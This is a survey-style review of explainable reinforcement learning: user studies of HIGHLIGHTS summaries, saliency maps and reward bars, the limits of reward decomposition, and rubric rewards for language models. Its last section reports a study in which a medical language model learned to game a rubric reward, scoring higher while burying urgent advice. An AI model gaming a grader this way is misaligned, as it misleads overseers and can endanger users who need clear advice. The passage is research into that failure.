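Users might benefit from seeing both a summary of what an agent does and a local explanation that shows something about why. Huber and colleagues tested this by adding saliency maps to clips. They believed theirs was the first user study of combined local and global explanations for reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers trained three DQNs on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. One received the usual game rewards, one received reward only for power pills, and one lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The game has nine joystick actions, several of which do the same thing, and two of the agents almost never used some of them. The Q-value of an action the agent has hardly tried can be arbitrarily low, which makes the gap between the best and worst Q-values meaningless, so the researchers switched to the gap between the best and second best. The new score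 also has a weakness here, because two joystick actions with the same effect can have nearly equal Q-values even in a critical state.

The 133 participants were in four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two watched clips around randomly sampled states. In each pair, one group saw plain video and the other saw video overlaid with a green saliency map. Each summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state and the ten states before and after it. Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in writing, and then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

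Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at naming the important objects than those who saw random clips, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001), and were more satisfied. Without the maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger player. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to the object scores with either kind of clip (p = 0.97 and 0.51). There were weak signs that the maps helped with other tasks. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps tended to write the best descriptions, and maps tended to help people who saw random clips choose the better player.

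Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. One wrote that they didn't know whether it was better for an agent to look around the board or concentrate on a small area. The maps were also hard to follow because they changed as the video played, although participants could pause it.

The maps were not ideal either. The researchers made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. When they tested the maps by replacing parts of the network with random weights, they found that the maps depended too little on the last layers and therefore did not distinguish well between actions. Viewers can't learn why the agent went left from a map that looks much the same for "left" and "right", so this experiment is weak evidence against local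 explanations in general.

### Summaries with reward bars

Septon and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Four groups of participants again saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. The team ran the study once with highway agents and once with Pacman agents, recruiting 164 people each time. After removing those who had failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they kept 127 people in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

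There were four highway agents, which earned different rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The three Pacman agents had different preferences among normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts, which Pacman can eat for a short time after a power pill. Participants saw eight states or clips for each highway agent and five for each Pacman agent. They saw reward bars for every action on the highway, but only for the chosen action in Pacman, because many of the other actions there were redundant. Participants then said which reward type in each pair the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

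Reward bars helped in both games. In Pacman, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The groups with bars also did better in the highway game, but the evidence is weaker. The four p-values lie between 0.014 and 0.018, three of them from one-sided tests, and none would meet the 0.0125 threshold set by a strict correction for four comparisons.

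HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only people who had no reward bars (p = 0.002). One participant who had seen HIGHLIGHTS clips described the agent that preferred power pills well, writing that Pacman would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around. Among people who had bars, those who also saw HIGHLIGHTS states did not do significantly better overall in either game than those who saw sampled states.

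There was a possible exception where two priorities were close, as speeding up and changing lanes were for the Fast and Furious agent. Participants judged it as follows:

| Participants saw | Format | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled states | Video | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | Video | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Sampled states and bars | Still images | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
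| HIGHLIGHTS states and bars | Still images | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 |

The combination has the highest score, but its interval overlaps widely with the one for bars on sampled states, so the difference of 0.11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked out this agent after seeing the results. The difference between people who saw bars and people who didn't is more convincing. People who saw only videos did no better than guessing, which would again be right about a third of the time. They may have done worse, perhaps because lane changes are easier to see than changes in speed.

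The Pacman agent that preferred blue ghosts was even harder. Its component values for ghosts and normal pills were nearly equal. Participants were right 31 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS clips and reward bars together, 30 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, 20 per cent with bars on sampled states and 12 per cent with sampled clips alone. For this agent, the choice of states apparently mattered more than the bars, but participants did no better than guessing in any condition.

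As in other studies, participants' opinions did not reflect how accurate they were. Satisfaction did not differ between the highway groups. In Pacman, the group with sampled clips gave the lowest rating, 4.93. The other three groups gave ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, although participants who saw reward bars were far more accurate than those who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips.

### How far the result for reward bars carries

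Septon and colleagues suspect that the task suited reward bars too well. Participants had to identify which reward an agent prioritises, and a bar chart of rewards comes close to displaying the answer. It came even closer in Pacman, because the bars show the same Q-values that the researchers used, along with the agents' actions, to decide the correct answers. The researchers observed both over several games because the maze contains so many normal pills that the size of a reward is a poor guide to what the agent will pursue.

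The clips might have helped more with other questions. A user who wants to know whether the car brakes in time, or which of two cars drives better, needs to see behaviour in difficult situations. Amir and Amir's experiments show that HIGHLIGHTS helps with the second question. *xSRL* (2024) also supports the idea that the task matters. Its participants answered questions about agents that navigated safely or unsafely, and the local explanations covered the states with the highest estimated risk.

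| Explanation | Correct, unsafe agents | Correct, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Here the global explanation was more useful than the local one, the reverse of the result for reward bars. Adding the local explanation to the global one brought no improvement for the unsafe agents and less than four percentage points for the safe ones. The explanations also differed from those of Septon and colleagues, so the difference in task may not be the only cause of the reversal.

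A second reason for caution is that the groups with and without bars also saw different formats. Septon and colleagues thought that people would need time to read the bars, so they showed still images to the groups with bars and videos to the groups without. If the videos contained useful information that the still images lacked, the bars also had to make up for that loss, and their real benefit could be larger than the results suggest. If people study still images more carefully than videos, the benefit could be smaller. A group that saw still images without bars would have helped to separate these effects.

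Using still images also weakened the test of combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars. HIGHLIGHTS was designed to show a state with the steps before and after it, but the groups with bars saw only the state. The experiment tested whether HIGHLIGHTS picks better frames to show with bars, but did not test whether bars and clips together beat bars alone. The later COViz studies paired bars with video, and the combination clearly beat either part alone, although the videos showed an alternative outcome as well as the agent's own behaviour.

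HIGHLIGHTS may also choose the wrong states for questions about priorities. On the highway, the largest gaps between the best and worst actions probably occur when a wrong move would cause a crash and end the run. All four agents have reason to avoid a crash, whatever their other rewards. A state with a small gap can reveal more about their priorities. Suppose speeding up has component values of 20 for speed and 10 for lane changes, and moving left has 12 and 17.8. The totals are 30 and 29.8, so with no other actions the importance score is only 0.2, and HIGHLIGHTS would skip the state. Yet the bars would show the agent giving up 7.8 of the lane-change reward for 8 of the speed reward, which is what a user needs to judge two close priorities. A program with access to the component values could search for such trade-offs directly, by looking for states where the differences between two actions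 are large for individual reward types but nearly cancel in total.

Finally, the agents learned with HRA, so each bar assumed a future in which the agent pursued that reward alone. This need not harm participants' performance on the task, and could even help. For example, suppose a simplified car can either speed up for a reward of 8 or change lanes for a reward of 5 at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under HRA, its bars for speeding up are 80 for speed and 45 for lane changes. The true values are 80 and 0, because the car will always speed up. A participant would correctly answer that speed has priority, but a passenger who used the same bars to predict the car's behaviour would wrongly expect many lane changes. High scores in these experiments therefore show that people could rank the rewards from the bars, but the experiments did not test whether the bars would help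 people predict what the agent does next.

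## Which agents and rewards can be split into named parts

The car behind the lorry was an easy case for reward bars because its reward was a sum, a passenger would recognise the names of the parts, and the agent received each part separately during training. Many agents don't meet at least one of these conditions. For example, if a human trainer gives the agent a single mark out of ten, nobody knows how much of the mark was for safety. An agent can also meet all three conditions and still choose its actions in a way that component values don't explain.

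### Rewards with one part, and rewards that do not add up

A chess program usually earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Splitting this reward into named parts for winning and losing would hardly help explain its moves. Without draws or discounting, a 70 per cent chance of winning gives the parts values of 0.7 and −0.3, and either value can be calculated from the other. If draws are possible, the two values together also give the chance of a draw, but they still don't show whether a move protects the king or wins a pawn. The developer could add rewards for those things, but the program might then pursue them at the expense of winning. Potential-based shaping, the textbook way to add rewards, would avoid this, but each added part would have the same value for every move in a given position, so it wouldn't show why the program preferred one.

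Other rewards have several ingredients that don't add up. Suppose a courier robot earns 1 if a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged, and nothing otherwise. It can take a fast, bumpy road or a slow, smooth one, and the chances of delay and damage are independent:

| Road | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of no damage | Chance of both | Sum of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
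| Slow | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.3 |

The robot should take the slow road. If the developer replaced the reward with one point for punctuality and one for care, the robot would take the fast road. The developer could keep the original preference by giving half a point under each name only when the parcel is both on time and undamaged, but the two bars would then always be equal and contain no more information than the total. The developer could also train separate forecasts of delay and damage. These might help a user, but they would not add up to the Q-value, so they could not fully explain the choice.

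Thresholds cause the same trouble. If an agent earns a bonus for selling 100 tickets, the 60th sale is worth something only if the agent sells another 40. The developer can keep a reward like this whole and separate it from the other rewards. For example, if the courier robot also loses reward for using fuel, the explanation can show one bar for "delivered on time and undamaged" and another for fuel.

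A reward can also have too many parts. Suppose a delivery van earns a separate reward at each of 200 addresses. Turning left has an advantage for 110 of them and a disadvantage for the other 90, and all the differences are the same size. A minimal sufficient explanation would have to list 91 addresses for the advantages alone. Grouping them by district would shorten the list but could hide trade-offs within a district.

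### When a separate network chooses the action

In an actor-critic agent, a developer can split the estimates of the value network (the critic) into component values, much as in a drDQN, but a separate network (the actor) chooses the action without adding them up. Suppose a car can brake or swerve, and its critic gives these invented values:

| | Progress | Safety | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | −1 | 1 |
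| Swerve | 4 | −4 | 0 |

A DQN with these Q-values would brake. An actor instead gives each action a probability. In soft actor-critic, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, training adjusts the probabilities π(a) to minimise the average of

α log π(a) − Q(s, a)

where α sets how strongly the method rewards unpredictable behaviour, which helps the agent explore. The probabilities that minimise this are proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 1, the car brakes 73 per cent of the time and swerves 27 per cent of the time.

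When the agent swerves, the component values favour braking. Swerving scores 2 higher than braking on progress but 3 lower on safety. The advantages don't outweigh the disadvantages, so no minimal sufficient explanation exists.

A developer can remove the randomness after training by always taking the actor's most probable action, but that may not be the action the critic scores highest, because training moves the actor towards the critic's scores in small steps. If the critic scored swerving higher until recently, the actor might still give swerving a probability of 60 per cent, and the car would swerve. The bars show the critic's forecast for each action, which helps explain how training shaped the actor. Before presenting them as the reason for a choice, a developer should at least check that the chosen action has the highest total.

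Soft actor-critic maximises the reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, so MacGlashan and colleagues give the bonus its own component. The values in the chart add up to the total only if this component is included, but few passengers would know how to interpret a bar labelled "randomness".

A split critic is still useful to developers. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. In one run, the forward reward influenced the agent more than the penalty did, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer advance. In the second case, the penalty's influence suggested that the agent preferred standing still to falling. Early in training, the penalty seemed to discourage agents from trying to walk. When the researchers reduced its weight to 0.01 and gradually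 raised it to 1, the agents made significantly more progress early on.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between component values and choices is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the rewards it actually collected. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common example, the critic usually estimates the value of a state, not of each action. A developer can split that estimate by reward type, but this gives one set of bars for the whole situation, so a user can't compare braking with swerving.

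### Robots, video streams and self-adapting software

The reward in a robot task often depends only on whether the robot succeeds. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe such rewards as non-decomposable and design new ones based on properties that people can see. In one simulation, a robot arm with a suction cup had to pick up coloured cubes and leave bowls alone. It earned a shape reward of 1 for picking up a cube and 0 for a bowl, plus a colour reward that rose from red to purple.

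For each action, the arm chose a point in an image of the table and tried to pick something up there. This choice was easier to explain than a small movement such as "left", which could lead to any of several objects. The agent used drQ's rule to learn one map of values for shape and another for colour, then picked the point where the sum of the two values was highest. It made the best available choice 90.9 per cent of the time, against 87.6 per cent for an agent trained on the total reward. The bars showed, for example, that the agent rejected a purple bowl because of its shape and a green cube because of its colour.

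However, the new reward does not quite match the original task. On the researchers' colour scale, orange earns one fifth, which implies 0 for red and 1 for purple. A purple bowl then earns as much as a red cube, although the arm is supposed to pick up only cubes. The names of the parts can also mislead. In one example, a red cube had a shape value of 0.745 and the chosen blue cube only 0.516, although they had the same shape. The gap might reflect how easy each was to grasp, what the arm would pick up next, or an error in the network. Lu and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

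In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) split the reward of agents that adjust video for virtual reality, augmented reality and cloud gaming. Each agent set the data rate of one user's video on a simulated 5G network. A higher rate can improve the picture but also congest the network. Earlier work had rewarded the agents with a quality index from 1 to 5. The top grade required both the arrival of at least 99 per cent of data packets and a delay of no more than 7 milliseconds, so the index was not a sum of separate scores for delivery and delay. The researchers replaced it with separate rewards for short delay, packet delivery and data rate.

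Packet delivery had the largest component value for almost every agent, algorithm and distance from the base station, and the researchers concluded that it contributed most to the decisions. But a component with a large value may have little influence on a decision if its value is nearly as large for the other actions. The researchers also compared each chosen data rate with the average of the higher or lower ones, and found only advantages. The formula they give cannot produce a disadvantage, because it starts from the highest value of each component at any data rate. Suppose the delay values for a low, medium and high rate are 3, 2 and 1, and the agent chooses medium. Its choice is worse than the low rate by 1 on delay, but the formula gives 0. The lack of disadvantages therefore doesn't show that the agents faced no trade-offs. This study, too, used only simulations and tested no users.

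Split rewards can also help explain software that reconfigures itself while running. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) introduced XRL-DINE, which combines split rewards with a method for picking out important decisions. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of XRL-DINE with 54 software engineers, the kind of people who would have to debug such a system. The robot and video explanations have not been through a user study.

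Even when a reward is a sum, a chart of its parts can be unhelpful. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) trained a PPO agent to move bicycles between five hire stations. The agent lost 100 for each bicycle a station was short and 0.01 for each bicycle it moved. The largest transfer, ten bicycles, therefore carried a penalty of 0.1, a thousandth of the penalty for one missing bicycle. If a chart showed both penalties, the bar for moving bicycles would be too small to see. Splitting the shortages by station would probably be more useful, because an operator could see which station the agent was trying to supply.

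Gajcin and colleagues used a different kind of explanation, which shows a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. Their four methods found such a state for 99 of the 100 states tested. The fastest method took less than a millisecond per state but needed many hours of training first, and only 82 per cent of the states it produced were plausible. The other three produced only plausible states but took 35 to 191 seconds for each, which could be too long for an operator waiting to approve a transfer.

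### Asking a control agent questions in ordinary language

A language model can explain a decision in writing, which an operator may prefer to a chart. Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the robot's component values and asked why the robot chose the blue cube over the red one. ChatGPT correctly answered that the blue cube's advantage in colour outweighed its disadvantage in shape. But it had not examined the robot's network and only put into words the numbers the researchers gave it, some of which were wrong. For example, they listed the difference in shape value between the chosen point and another point on a blue cube as −0.09, but the values 0.516 and 0.426 give +0.09. A simple program could have caught the mistake by checking that the component differences added up to the difference between the two Q-values.

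TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues that explained the controller of four water tanks, gives the language models more to do. One model reads the question and chooses a tool, others write and check any code, and another describes the result. Ordinary code does the calculations:

| Question | What the code computes | What the language models supply besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurement mattered most? | Each measurement's contribution to the pump voltage | Choice of tool |
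| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Rewards of each type in a simulated run | Code that splits the reward |
| What if it were more conservative? | A simulated run with smoother voltages | A number to represent "conservative" |
| What if a simple on-off rule took over? | A simulated run under that rule | Code for the rule |

The system uses DeepSHAP to explain the role of the measurements. DeepSHAP compares the actor's output with the actor's average output and divides the difference among the inputs. The controller is a soft actor-critic agent, in which the actor is the network that chooses the voltage, so DeepSHAP explains that choice. The simulated rewards show the consequences of the choice.

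For the "conservative" question, the program moves each new voltage only a fraction α of the way from its previous value to the agent's choice. In one example α was 0.3, so if the agent raised the voltage from 4 to 6, the conservative version would raise it only to 4.6 at that step. The simulation shows exactly what happens when α is 0.3, but a person might have meant something else by "conservative".

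With a few examples to follow, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions. This measures how well the system interprets questions, not whether its answers are right. In one answer, the system explained that the agent was mainly trying to correct the water level in the second tank, because that tank had the largest penalty immediately after the action. But a large penalty shows only that the level was far from its target, and almost any action might have led to the same penalty at first. To show that the agent gave the second tank priority, the system would need to compare the penalties with those that follow another action.

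Kim and colleagues themselves judged the quality of the answers and did not test them on plant operators. They also report correcting an error in their DeepSHAP code. The correction slightly changed the results and the written explanations, whose original wording had given readers no sign of the error.

### Language models trained on named criteria

Language models are often trained by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response piece by piece, and a program then gives the complete response a reward. In many systems, this program is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and it produces one number with no named parts.

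*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains a bad response by finding the training comparisons that gave it a high reward. The paper describes this link as indirect, because a high reward only makes the response more likely. The link can be weak, since the training method also penalises changes from the original model. Suppose the original model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 1 and 2. With a penalty weight of 1, ideal training would multiply each probability by exp(reward) and rescale them to add up to 1. The model would still give response A 77 per cent of the time, even though A has the lower reward, so the reward can't be the reason A is more likely.

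A newer approach uses a rubric, a list of named criteria that another language model checks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k s(c_k, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, s is the score for criterion c_k and w_k is its weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so a response that meets three of four criteria earns 0.75. As Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward. Of two medical answers that score 0.75, one may have left out the advice to call an ambulance and the other a reminder to drink water.

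The separate verdicts show why a response scored well, but the model does not use them to write it. A common training method generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's total reward with the average. If the average is 0.5, training makes a response that earns 0.75 more likely as a whole, including any sentences that met no criterion. The model never learns a component value for "mentions the ambulance", and after training it normally writes without a rubric. The verdicts are therefore even less directly connected to the model's choices than a split critic's component values, which predict future rewards.

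The rubric verdicts would explain a choice if they helped to make it. Suppose a system wrote eight responses, scored each against the rubric and showed the user the one with the highest total. The verdicts would then explain why the system picked that response over the other seven, but not why the model wrote any of them.

Named criteria can help a developer see what training has changed. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small language model on prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The model's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training data. Scores for each criterion showed that the model had improved most on style, phrasing and format but still failed some criteria for content and factual accuracy.

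A rising total can also hide serious harm, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found with Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained to answer medical questions. The study measured rubric coverage, the kind of score used in training, and appropriateness, which uses separate criteria written by physicians. A language model graded both.

| Model | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
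| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum made the answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care. Two language models also compared medical answers without being given any criteria. The one that had done the marking chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of pairs, and the other chose it in 94 per cent.

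The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out that advice and more than make up the lost points by naming an item, just as the robot arm could make up for picking a bowl by picking a purple one.

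To remedy this, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Each group also had a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled the group's credit. This reduced the damage, but appropriateness remained well below its original level.

A reward is harder to split when it gives credit for a group of criteria only if all of them are met. Suppose a group is worth one point and has three criteria, which the model meets independently. If the model meets two of them 80 per cent of the time each, raising its success rate on the third from 80 to 100 per cent adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 to the group's expected credit. If it meets those two only 20 per cent of the time each, the same improvement adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A single criterion therefore has no fixed value, and a chart of this reward would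 need one bar for each group.
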